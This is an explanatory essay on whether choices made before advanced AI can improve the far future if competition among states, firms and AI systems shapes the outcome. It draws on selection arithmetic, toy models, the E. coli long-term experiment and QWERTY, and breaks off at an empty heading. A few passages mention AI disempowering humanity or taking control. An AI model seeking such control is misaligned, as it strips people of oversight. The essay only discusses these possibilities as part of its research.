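# Can choices made before advanced AI change how good the long-run future is, if competition shapes the outcome?

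## What does the question ask, and what would settle it?

Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that can do at least nearly all the economically and militarily important work that people do. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether choices made before it arrives can improve civilisation thousands or millions of years later. Some think early decisions, such as which kind of AI comes first and who controls it, will set the course for what follows. Others expect competition between states, firms and AI systems to decide the outcome regardless of those decisions. If they are right, the only choice that matters may seem to be whether to build advanced AI at all.

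In a three-paragraph post of April 2024, *The first future and the best future*, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of AI, argued that early decisions matter. She set aside the danger that AI will kill everyone, the starting point of many arguments for slowing AI down, and said care might still be worth more than speed because the systems people build now will shape later ones. If the first roughly human-level AI were a brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software), she would expect events to unfold quite differently than if it resembled GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. She thinks people who push for speed are asking for "the first future to which there is a path", when humanity may be on a rare plateau from which it could climb very different hills.

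Grace hedges the claim and does not say how an early difference would last into the far future. Her one example is about the sequence of events, and very different sequences can lead to the same outcome.

None of the comments under the LessWrong version of the post raises the objection from competition. In the closest one, a reader asks how going slower would produce more care, and how care would produce a better outcome. That reader had studied the history of technology and found no trade-off between speed and good results. Others replied that time brings information, that first designs are seldom the best (one example was the QWERTY keyboard), and that AI may leave less room for trial and error than earlier technologies did. Another reader doubted that humans could predict a transhuman future, let alone steer it precisely, and another feared that the coordination needed for a delay would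 raise the risk of permanent totalitarian rule. These are doubts about foresight and politics. The objection from competition goes further. It holds that even if people foresaw everything and governed well, rivals would later compete away whatever they built.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, comes much closer to this objection in a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum. As long as strong competitive pressures or substantial random drift remain, he writes, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". Under competitive pressure, actors that give up advantage for other goals tend to lose resources or influence to those that do not. Garfinkel's example is the last ten thousand years, when nobody decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common. He thinks the available technology favoured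 some kinds of society over others, and that changes in people's values were to a significant extent a result of this.

### The argument from competition

Set out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Competition between states, firms and AI systems continues after advanced AI arrives.
2. Competition selects the same winners whatever the starting point.
3. Earlier choices therefore change the route that civilisation takes and leave its destination as it was.
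4. Building advanced AI, or declining to build it, does change the destination.
5. So the choice whether to build it is the only one that matters in the long run.

Garfinkel does not assert the whole chain, and it is possible to accept the early steps and reject the later ones.

The destination is the lasting condition, or narrow range of conditions, into which civilisation eventually settles. An endless cycle of boom and bust would count as a destination. The route is everything that happens on the way. Convergence occurs when different starting points lead to the same destination, and path-dependence when the destination depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. An action's effects wash out if they fade until the future is as it would have been without the action. The route may be very long, and it matters to everyone who lives along it, but the argument from competition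 concerns only the destination.

Step 1, that competition continues, is a forecast. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two ways it could be wrong. A single power or alliance could dominate the world. Alternatively, rivals could remain under defence dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them, so nobody can take much from others. How likely each is depends on how quickly a small lead in AI grows into a large one, whether new weapons favour attack or defence, and whether hostile states can bind themselves to an agreement.

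The argument depends mostly on step 2, the claim that the same winners emerge whatever the starting conditions. Evidence on this comes from biology and history, where populations and societies have sometimes started differently but faced similar pressures. The answer also depends on whether an actor has to abandon its values to win. AI researchers call it strategy-stealing when an actor copies whatever strategy gains influence fastest. If actors with good values can do this, their values don't put them at a disadvantage, and the initial mix of values could persist.

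In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the idea that nearly every surviving civilisation would end up as one sort of society. They imagine an immortal dictator who holds all power, and whose society could turn out in many different ways depending on what the dictator wanted. They also expect that future people will understand the evolutionary forces acting on them and will be able to coordinate to prevent outcomes those forces would otherwise produce. Both are good points, but they mainly count against the forecast that competition continues. A dictator has no competitors, and people who coordinate against evolutionary forces have at least partly suspended the competition. The paper leaves largely open the separate question of what competition would do if nobody suspended it.

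Step 3, that earlier choices affect only the route, follows if competition both continues and picks exactly the same winners. If competition only rules out some destinations, earlier choices can still decide which of the others civilisation reaches. The relevant evidence is how long the effects of past events have lasted. A reader of Garfinkel's note pointed out that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and long-lasting, and added that Europe has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He still thinks that technology and economics dominate over longer spans. He guesses that without their influence, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from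 that of 10,000 BC. Even if he is right, that leaves room for other causes.

Step 4, that building or not building advanced AI changes the destination, is hard to reconcile with the steps before it. If competition selects the same winners whatever the starting point, a country that declines to build advanced AI loses ground to one that builds it, and the world reaches the same destination anyway. The world could abstain permanently only if competition no longer decided such outcomes. Technological determinists, who hold that physical and economic facts fix which technologies appear and roughly when, would deny that this is possible.

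MacAskill notes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that an AI which disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation. Human extinction might not leave the world empty either. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than half. He also thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos if higher intelligence never evolved again on Earth. These figures are guesses, but the argument does not depend on them. Anyone who thinks that preventing an AI takeover improves the long run must believe that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one. Because they are already comparing two inhabited futures, they cannot also hold that such comparisons are impossible in principle. They therefore need a specific reason for refusing to compare, say, a future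 under American hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony. Convergence would be such a reason, which brings the argument back to step 2.

Step 5 depends on the word "only". One other choice with a lasting and foreseeable effect on the destination would refute it, whether that choice concerned the timing of advanced AI, its design, or who controls it.

### Influence and control

Garfinkel's remark about generations is about control, the power to choose an outcome. Influence is weaker, and a group has it if its actions shift the odds. Garfinkel allows in a footnote that notable individuals and groups, such as the early Christians, sometimes have a fairly lasting and important influence. But the early Christians did not choose the modern world, and many of its features would have appalled them.

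Steering means acting to make better long-run outcomes more likely, given that civilisation survives. It requires influence, but not control, so it may be possible even though nobody chose the rise of farming or of the modern economy. To settle whether it is, we would also need to know whether different actions at the time would have led to a different kind of farming society, and whether the difference would have lasted.

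Control may also become possible. Garfinkel lists the concern that humanity could miss a rare opportunity to coordinate strongly and lock various things in. Lock-in makes a state of affairs so stable that it lasts for an extremely long time. He adds that missing the opportunity is bad only if the people who seized it would have chosen something better than the default outcome.

### Surviving and doing well

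A civilisation can survive and still turn out badly, or turn out tolerably and fall far short of what it could have been. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the two problems with a simple model:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance of surviving this century. F is the expected value of the future given survival, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, figures MacAskill says are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the threats as they are but making the future as good as possible given survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

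The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, the most cautious pair of estimates (65% and 50%) lowers the ratio to about two. The ratio also measures only how much there is to gain. If competition fixes F, nobody can gain any of the 72 points. MacAskill and Trammell concede that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability (whether effort makes any difference).

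In the same example, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. So even if competition determines most of what happens after advanced AI, trying to steer the future could still be worthwhile, provided that competition leaves a little room to influence the outcome and somebody knows how to use it.

The word "survival" can cause confusion. MacAskill and Assadi call any event that leaves the future nearly worthless an existential catastrophe. This includes the case where evolutionary processes irrevocably erode everything of value while some kind of civilisation carries on. So the worst results of competition count as failures to survive, and preventing them raises S. The question about competition is easier to state if "survival" means that civilisation continues, well or badly, and "steering" means trying to make it continue well.

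The same paper divides the effect of any action into two parts. The existential impact comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the trajectory impact comes from changing the value of the future if no catastrophe occurs. An action can improve one and worsen the other. MacAskill and Assadi's example is a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but, by entrenching authoritarian control, make civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of time. On their numbers, the world is better off without that government. If the argument from competition is sound, institutional changes made before advanced AI would have no trajectory impact, so the 5% loss could not last.

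### What an action needs in order to matter

Replying to the view that everything short of extinction washes out, MacAskill sets three requirements in *Persistent Path-Dependence* for an action to matter in the long run:

- Its effect could easily have failed to happen, had history gone another way.
- The effect lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation.
- Its direction is predictable, so that knowing about it should change what one expects the far future to be worth.

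The argument from competition targets the requirement that effects last. History gives it some support, since few arrangements have endured for long. MacAskill answers that past flux is weak evidence about the future, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in a single slot. The comparison shows that a turbulent history can end in a stable state, but not that the state depends on anything people did on purpose. Predictability has to be a separate requirement because a gambler who can nudge the ball gains nothing if they cannot foresee where it will land.

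One of MacAskill's examples could meet all three. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States led in building advanced AI, and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have moved the long-run future in a direction they preferred. Both are big assumptions, but the example shows that an action can matter through a lock-in that comes long after it, using technology that nobody at the time could have imagined.

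Grace's example does less well. A different kind of AI could have come first, although language models are now so far ahead of brain emulation that little of that choice remains. Someone who thinks competition shapes the outcome would dispute that the difference would last. Grace also does not say whether a world that began with brain emulations would be better or worse than one that began with something like GPT. Her post gives a reason to take time over the choice, but someone would still have to find out which start leads to a better future.

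## Why might competition decide where the future ends up?

People who expect the design of the first advanced AI to make no lasting difference can appeal to a process like natural selection. Animals, firms, states, religious communities and AI systems can all differ from their competitors and pass on their traits or policies, and some of those traits make them grow faster than others. If this goes on for long enough, the fastest growers come to hold nearly everything, whether or not anyone wanted them to.

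### The arithmetic of selection

Imagine two groups of states. One puts everything it can into expansion and grows at 3% a year. The other spends part of its income on things its people value for their own sake, and grows at 2%. The expanding group starts with 1% of the world's resources. Its share x then changes according to

x(t) / (1 − x(t)) = [x(0) / (1 − x(0))] × e^((a − b)t)

where a and b are the two growth rates and t is the time in years. To go from a 1% share to a 99% share, the ratio between the groups' holdings has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, which is a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19. Dividing by a gap of 0.01 gives about 920 years, and dividing by a gap of 1 (100 percentage points) gives about nine. Both figures assume continuous growth. If growth compounds once a year, they come to roughly 940 and 13.

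The starting share matters little. If the expanding group began with a millionth of the world's resources instead of a hundredth, it would still reach 99% in about 1,840 years, which is only twice as long. This is the best support for step 2 of the argument from competition, the claim that the same winners emerge whatever the starting conditions. Early choices could stop the takeover only by eliminating all the fast growers and keeping new ones from appearing, or by changing which traits lead to growth.

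The slower group still gets richer in this example. After 920 years of 2% growth, it is almost 100 million times as rich as when it began, and the world economy is about ten billion times larger. So much growth is hard to believe, but the formula depends only on the gap between the rates. If the economy has stopped growing, the same gap means that the faster group gains only what the slower group loses.

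The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that the further ahead people look, the more competition limits what they can achieve. For example, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year, but it is much less likely to stay profitable for decades. He complains that people who say they care about the distant future mostly debate what they want and assume that someone will control competition.

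### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition has pushed in a direction hardly anyone would have picked. Assadi compares that future with what the dominant actors would have done if they could have set the world's course before the competition began. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody doesn't count, because those actors might have agreed to it. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election or a regulated market, doesn't count either.

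The definition doesn't depend on whether the future is good or bad, or on whether the people living in it approve of it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that the survivors will probably think their world is reasonable, because many things work better when the people involved want them to be that way.

He describes two ways this could happen. Technology might stop advancing, so that whichever practices are advantageous at that point stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the actors value, so that even if they later ended the competition and chose a future deliberately, they would choose it based on those changed values.

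Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future, and he doesn't see how humanity could avoid it without at least one of these. He doesn't estimate how likely such a future is, but he claims that ruling it out would be a serious mistake.

In an evolutionary future, different starting points need not lead to the same outcome. An outcome that nobody chose may still have depended on accidents along the way. Assadi's historical evidence therefore shows more clearly that people have lacked control than that a different start would have led to the same outcome.

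### The case of agriculture

Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies supported larger populations. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, almost everyone lived by farming. Assadi thinks genetic research on the spread of farming through Europe fits this account.

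Assadi claims that most people would not have chosen farming. He relies mainly on work by the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009), which he cites as evidence that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. If that is right, farming spread because farmers were better at winning territory, even though it made individuals worse off. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity.

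The evidence that foragers worked short hours is weaker than popular accounts suggest. A well-known estimate is that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa worked only 12 to 19 hours a week. According to a textbook quoted in Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, that estimate included time spent finding food in the bush but not preparing it, making tools, fetching water or caring for children. With those included, they worked well over 40 hours. Researchers estimate that the Ache of Paraguay, another foraging people, worked nearly 70 hours a week.

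Karnofsky also doubts that foragers were healthy or peaceful. In figures from modern foraging societies, about 20% of children died before age one and 35% before 15. Average heights were low, which suggests poor nutrition in childhood. Among the three nomadic societies he lists, violent deaths ranged from 42 to 330 per 100,000 people a year, compared with a high estimate of about 35 for the world today.

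Most of these comparisons are with the modern world, though, and Assadi's example needs a comparison with early farmers. In one of Karnofsky's sources, which comes closer, life expectancy at each age among modern foragers was similar to that in Sweden in the 1750s, so thousands of years of agriculture had apparently done little to lengthen life. Karnofsky tentatively thinks life was probably somewhat better before farming than immediately after it. That supports Assadi's example, but it suggests a much smaller decline than a fall from Eden.

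It is harder to know what people at the time would have chosen. Assadi concedes in the interview that no memoirs survive explaining why people became farmers, and he calls his version a "plausible big picture account". Some may have taken up farming because it was their best local option. That would still fit his definition if they disliked the world that resulted from everyone doing the same. Nobody knows what hunter-gatherers would have said about the whole sequence, including the wealth and long lives of most people today.

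### Whether humanity has ever been in control

Garfinkel uses the same history to question the fear that humanity could lose control of its future to AI. He writes that nobody chose or even really understood the transition to the modern world, so people may not have had that control to lose. He illustrates this with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans inside a simulation. Those humans have far less control over their own lives than hunter-gatherers had 20,000 years ago, but perhaps not much less control over the long-run future.

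He still sees reason to worry, because AI could produce a world that is much worse by present standards than farming was by the standards of foragers. Whether people will have less freedom to choose is a separate question. He also doesn't attribute such changes mainly to shifting values. People didn't take up farming because they had become more favorable to slavery or more willing to risk disease.

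One commenter answered that humanity might have the potential to control its future even if it has never done so, and that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) could destroy that potential. Another argued that AI will take control one way or the other, making the transition "our first and last opportunity to take control". This commenter considered that less likely than the weaker claim that AI offers one such opportunity, but important enough that most work on AI risk might reasonably assume it.

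Assadi's reply identifies a real weakness in arguing from history. People in the Stone Age could not coordinate across the world, so their failure to do so is poor evidence about people who might be able to. He thinks AI systems with stable goals could supply some of what was missing. But even if people gain the ability to choose their future, competitive pressures will continue until someone uses it.

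### What competition might eliminate

Farming left people recognisably human. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered cases where selection would go much further. He argued that we can't assume evolution will keep producing things worth having just because it produced consciousness and reason. Observers can only exist where evolution went well enough to produce them, so its success in their own past is weak evidence that it usually goes well. Even if the past trend had been inevitable, it could still end.

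In the scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, people upload their minds to computers and make many copies. Engineers learn to separate out individual mental abilities and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, later a language module, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, so they lose out to those that rent. The process could end in a rich and immensely complex society that contains no conscious beings.

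In another scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, workers remain conscious. Humour, love, art, sport and friendship came from tendencies that were useful to our ancestors. If those tendencies stop being useful, the most successful workers may be those who do nothing but repetitive labour, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Music and jokes can show off qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does, but Bostrom doubts that this would do much to help them survive. Many such displays are tied to sexual selection, and uploads would reproduce without sex. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence of its abilities than a song would. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the public destruction of wealth by rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest.

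Both scenarios assume that consciousness or play is a handicap in competition. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve this. Separate modules might be hard to standardise, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might turn out to be about the size of a human mind. The scenarios are a reason not to assume that a competitive future will be good, but they don't show which traits would win.

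Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Less competitive agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the total falls towards zero, like the slower group in the 920-year example. He considers even the second outcome a disaster, because others would have used up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile. Someone who cares more about whether good lives continue than about what fraction of the cosmos they occupy could reasonably see it as a much smaller loss.

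States that expect to fall behind might abandon what they value before they do, so the effects of selection could appear long before selection has had time to work.

### Hanson's dreamtime

Rich countries today don't look much like this. Incomes are far above subsistence, people have fewer children than they could support, and governments keep many policies that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer.

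Hanson argues that the present is an exception, which he called the "dreamtime" in a 2009 essay. His *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) restates the essay's claim that both our distant ancestors and our distant descendants live in more fragmented worlds than ours, with slower growth, incomes closer to subsistence and behaviour better adapted to survival. Assadi says in the interview that a subsistence fisherman doesn't stay wrong for long about where the fish are. By contrast, people now have enough wealth to absorb their mistakes, so they can hold false beliefs and pursue goals that do nothing for their survival.

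Choices may matter more now than usual, because events seem to depend unusually heavily on quirks of human feeling and behaviour. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, calls the present an "age of spandrels", after the biological term for by-products of evolution. But if selection returns in full, it may remove whatever those quirks produced.

It could return because incomes stay high only while the economy grows faster than the population. Assadi suggests that the laws of nature probably allow a best or nearly best way to do most things, so growth from better technology must eventually slow. Settling space wouldn't change this. Bostrom notes that even if settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light, the resources they reached would grow only polynomially with time, while a population can grow exponentially.

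People disagree about whether human populations would grow like that. Bostrom points to the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, in which women had nine children on average. If children inherit a preference for large families, such groups should eventually make up most of the population. Assadi is unsure of this argument and recommends the paper *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*.

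One of Hanson's readers objected instead that competition between states could keep people out of poverty. A state that limited its population would have a surplus to spend on defence and expansion, and could defeat states full of people struggling to survive. Selection among states would then counteract the push towards subsistence from selection among individuals. The reader said this argument doesn't cover worlds dominated by AI or uploads, where very different rules would apply.

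### Copyable minds and faster growth

A human couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to mature. A digital mind could copy itself almost at once, and its copies would be ready to work, so Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until the copies could no longer afford to reproduce so often.

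At that point computers and electricity would set the limit. But even with a fixed supply of computers, one kind of mind could quickly replace another, because a computer's owner can stop running one program and start another. Farmers, by contrast, had to take land from the people living on it.

Faster economic growth would have a similar effect. If two economies are both growing at a few per cent a year, their growth rates can't differ by more than a few points. If advanced AI let one of them grow about 2.7-fold each year while the other didn't grow, the gap would be 100 points, and the nine-year calculation would apply. An advantage that now takes centuries to matter could become decisive within a single government's term.

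Which minds would win depends on how they get copied. If employers decide, they will copy the best workers, and Assadi suggests this could favour greater concentration, more enjoyment of work or more fear of doing it badly. If minds control their own reproduction, those most eager to copy themselves have an advantage. In a lawless world, the winners could be those best at seizing computers. These would be quite different futures, so even strong selection doesn't determine the outcome until something determines which traits it favours.

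The same pressure applies to space settlement, even with no employer involved. Nothing travels faster than light, so the first to reach a region may gain a lasting advantage there. Settlers who spent everything on the next voyage could claim a growing share of the frontier, while those who used resources for other things fell behind.

Exact copying could also work against selection, which needs differences to act on. Bostrom accepts that error-correcting codes could make random mutation negligible, but he expects new variants to appear anyway as minds learn, add abilities and combine with parts of other minds. Preventing all of this might require a completely static society. Even that would not prevent selection if the original population already included a few people happy to give up leisure and make endless copies of themselves, and he thinks it surely would include some.

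### What the case takes for granted

The calculation assumes perfect heredity, meaning that everyone in the fast-growing group, and everything it owns, stays with it. Suppose instead that a fraction m of the group goes over to the slower way of life each year and nobody moves back. Its share then settles at

1 − m / (a − b)

as long as m is smaller than the growth gap. With a gap of one point and a loss of 0.5% a year, the fast growers never get beyond half. With a loss of 1% a year, or a little over a fifth of each 25-year generation, they never take over at all. This is a serious problem for predictions based on the birth rates of religious communities, whose children can leave. It hardly affects the digital case. If the gap is 100 points, a 1% annual loss still leaves the fast growers with 99% of everything.

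Imitation also complicates heredity, because states copy policies from rivals they would otherwise lose to. A successful policy can therefore spread while the states that adopt it survive, along with much of what they value. Assadi grants that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than the replacement of one group by another does.

The argument also assumes rivalry. Faster-growing actors eliminate slower ones only if they need the same resources or can take them from each other. The reader who raised competition between states observed that the great powers have discouraged wars of conquest since 1945, and that weak states now survive where stronger neighbours would once have absorbed them. So rivalry can weaken, at least for some decades. Bostrom adds that intelligent agents, unlike plants and most animals, can form alliances, so the less efficient side in a struggle for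 resources might still win.

A trait also has to remain advantageous long enough to spread. If new technology changes what works every 50 years, a group that grows one percentage point faster per year than its rivals goes from a 1% share to only about 1.6% before conditions change. On Assadi's account, this is why the recent past may be a poor guide. Technology has changed too quickly for selection to establish the practices that suit it, and if progress slows, selection could catch up. With a 100-point advantage, progress would not need to slow, because 50 years would be long enough for five complete takeovers.

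Tomasik thinks people should be wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change, because it is often easy to construct convincing ones for opposite conclusions. That warning applies most to the digital cases, because nobody has yet observed a population of digital minds competing freely over many generations, and the large growth gap is an assumption.

Even a large gap supports step 2 only if it comes from the groups' traits and doesn't depend on which group is ahead. If holding more resources makes a group grow faster, an early lead can let it beat a rival that would have won from an equal start.

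## Does competition lead to the same place whatever the starting point?

The growth formula leaves out two things that could make different starting points lead to different outcomes, however strong the competition. First, being ahead can make it easier to get further ahead. Second, chance may decide which traits appear at all.

### Three small models

Suppose a civilisation is either mostly free or mostly unfree, and each century it has a 1% chance of switching from one to the other. A civilisation that starts free is more likely to be free later than one that starts unfree. Each century multiplies the gap between those two probabilities by 0.98 (1 minus the two switching chances), so the fraction of the gap that remains after n centuries is

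0.98^n

After 10,000 years, 13% of the original gap remains. After 50,000 years, about 0.004% remains, so the starting point has practically no effect by then. A free start still adds 5,000 years of freedom on average, nearly all of them in the first 20,000 years. If the civilisation lasts a million years, that is 0.5% of its life.

The effect of the starting point fades because free civilisations can become unfree and unfree ones can become free, not because of competition. Competitive pressure would make one of these changes more likely than the other. If free civilisations had a 1.9% chance per century of becoming unfree, and unfree ones had only a 0.1% chance of becoming free, the effect of the starting point would fade at the same rate, but civilisation would spend 95% of the long run unfree.

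Suppose instead that an unfree civilisation stays unfree forever, while a free one still has a 1% chance per century of becoming unfree. A civilisation that starts free then has a 63% chance of becoming unfree within 100 centuries and a better than 99% chance within 500. An early fall can't be undone, but it only brings forward what would have happened anyway. The argument from competition is similar, because once only fast growers remain, there are no slow growers left to revive the old way of life.

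For early events to matter forever, the alternative has to be able to last as well. Go back to a 1% chance of switching in each direction, and add a 1% chance each century that the current state becomes permanent, whichever it is (a world government or institutions enforced by AI might do this). A civilisation that starts free then has a two-in-three chance of ending up permanently free, and one that starts unfree has a one-in-three chance. If q is the chance of switching and k is the chance of becoming permanent, the lasting gap is

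k / (k + 2q)

If k is 0.1% instead of 1%, the gap is about five percentage points, which is small but lasts as long as civilisation does.

Competition can also preserve the effects of the starting point without any such lock. In a simple model, people in a large population meet at random in pairs. Cooperators earn 3 when they meet each other and 0 when they meet anyone else, while non-cooperators always earn 1. Each type then reproduces in proportion to its earnings. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x on average, which is more than the non-cooperators' 1 only when x is above one third. A population that starts with 40% cooperators has more than 99% after eight generations. Under the same rules, one that starts with 30% has less than 1% after six.

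The cooperative population ends up three times as rich, so selection inside a population need not lead to the better outcome. Convergence could return if the two populations compete with each other, because the rich one will probably win. Random mistakes might also push a population without cooperators over the threshold, but the wait can be extremely long. In a population of 30 where each member cooperates by mistake 1% of the time, 11 or more would do so together about once in 200 trillion rounds.

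Strong competition is therefore not enough to support step 2 of the argument from competition, the claim that the same winners emerge whatever the start. There must also be a way of life that wins even when it is rare, and that somebody will eventually find. The growth formula assumed that the expanding states would win even when rare, and those states already existed.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

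The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He expected evolution to take a radically different path every time. Richard Lenski has tried something similar with the bacterium *E. coli*. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes how he set up 12 populations of a single genotype in February 1988, in identical flasks where glucose was scarce. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture to fresh medium. Every 75 days, or about 500 generations, they freeze what remains, so that they can later revive the cells and rerun that part of the experiment.

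The flasks also contain citrate, which the original bacteria couldn't use as food. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use it. After 30 years, it was still the only one of the 12 populations to have evolved this ability, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018). The citrate users came to dominate that flask.

Citrate use could have been rare because it depended on the population's history, or because it required a single very improbable mutation. To test which was true, Zachary Blount and colleagues (2008) revived cells from different points in the history of the population that had evolved it and let them evolve again. If one unlikely mutation were enough, early and late samples should have been equally likely to evolve citrate use. It reappeared more readily in the later samples, which suggests that the population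 had already acquired something that made the final step easier.

The likely mechanism is that the value of a mutation can depend on earlier mutations. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, later changes would not depend on earlier ones. Leon and colleagues add that the population had to keep its potential to adapt until competition eased. On their account, strong competition can prevent an innovation by eliminating the lineages that might have evolved it.

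Even so, the experiment doesn't prove that the 12 populations would end up in different places. One success in about 345 flask-years (15 for the successful population and 30 for each of the other 11) is compatible with an average wait of a few centuries. In that case, all the populations might eventually evolve citrate use, as in the model where nobody can leave one of the states. But an estimate from a single event is very uncertain, and the true wait could be far longer. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, also question the popular interpretation and warn that the absence of further citrate users can give a misleading impression of contingency.

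It is also hard to tell when a population has settled. In the citrate flask, citrate users and non-users coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, or about four years, before the non-users died out (Turner, Blount and Lenski 2015, *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*). Someone who stopped watching after three years would have described a stable mixture. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that all the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, though biologists might once have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand.

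Other cases in biology favour convergence. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* cites the standard example of *Anolis* lizards, which have repeatedly split into a range of specialised forms on different Caribbean islands. The 2010 paper *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* gives examples from microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of life, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming, and both evolved forms that thrive in extreme heat and extreme salt.

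How much convergence researchers find depends partly on the level of detail they examine. The title *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* indicates that, in an experiment with viruses, history affected which genes changed but not the resulting traits. Societies could likewise converge on armies, trade and accounting while continuing to differ in religion or in how they treat animals. If those differences have a large effect on how good the future is, much of its value would remain undecided despite the convergence.

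### Keyboards and engines

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur studied how buyers in a market choose between two new technologies, A and B. The buyers arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each purchase changes how attractive that technology is to the next buyer.

Suppose buyers are choosing between technologies A and B. A buyer's natural preference is worth 10 points, and each earlier sale of a technology makes it worth one point more. At first, people buy what they prefer, so which technology leads depends on the order in which buyers arrive. Once A leads by 11 sales, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. The same happens if B gets 11 ahead. On average, one of them reaches that lead after 121 sales. An economist who knew every cost and every preference could predict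 that one technology would take over, but not which one.

If each sale makes a technology less attractive, an early lead shrinks. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so later buyers turn to the alternative. In Arthur's model, the two technologies then end up with equal shares, whatever order the buyers came in. Technologies compete whether sales make them more or less attractive, but the order of buyers matters only while sales keep making them more attractive. If the gains from experience run out early enough, both technologies can survive.

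Arthur thinks the petrol car may have won this way. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars, so manufacturers switched, and petrol cars kept improving because people kept building them. He cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car could weigh about the same as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. But this compares a technology with seventy years of mass production behind it to one that existed mostly on paper, and Arthur advises caution about such claims.

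The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his machine's type bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made this a textbook example of how an accident can lock in an inferior standard. Arthur had already called the layout "manifestly inefficient", citing a report that typists were 35% faster on the rival Dvorak layout.

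In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Three ergonomic studies they discuss put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. An advantage that small might never repay the cost of retraining.

Their criticism weakens the claim that the market chose badly, but it has little effect on the claim that history decided which keyboard won. A choice between two equally good keyboards can still be path-dependent, like the choice between driving on the left and on the right. Arthur gives the example of the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral, whose hand runs anticlockwise. Other clocks also ran that way until the convention died out after about 1550, which left nobody worse off.

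The dispute does suggest a limit on what accidents can preserve, because the larger the advantage of the alternative, the more someone gains by switching to it. The differences that survive competition for a long time may therefore be mostly those that have little effect on competitive success. That would be a reason to doubt that a virtue will last because it came first if it puts those who hold it at a competitive disadvantage, but a much weaker reason if the disadvantage is very small.

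### The end of slavery

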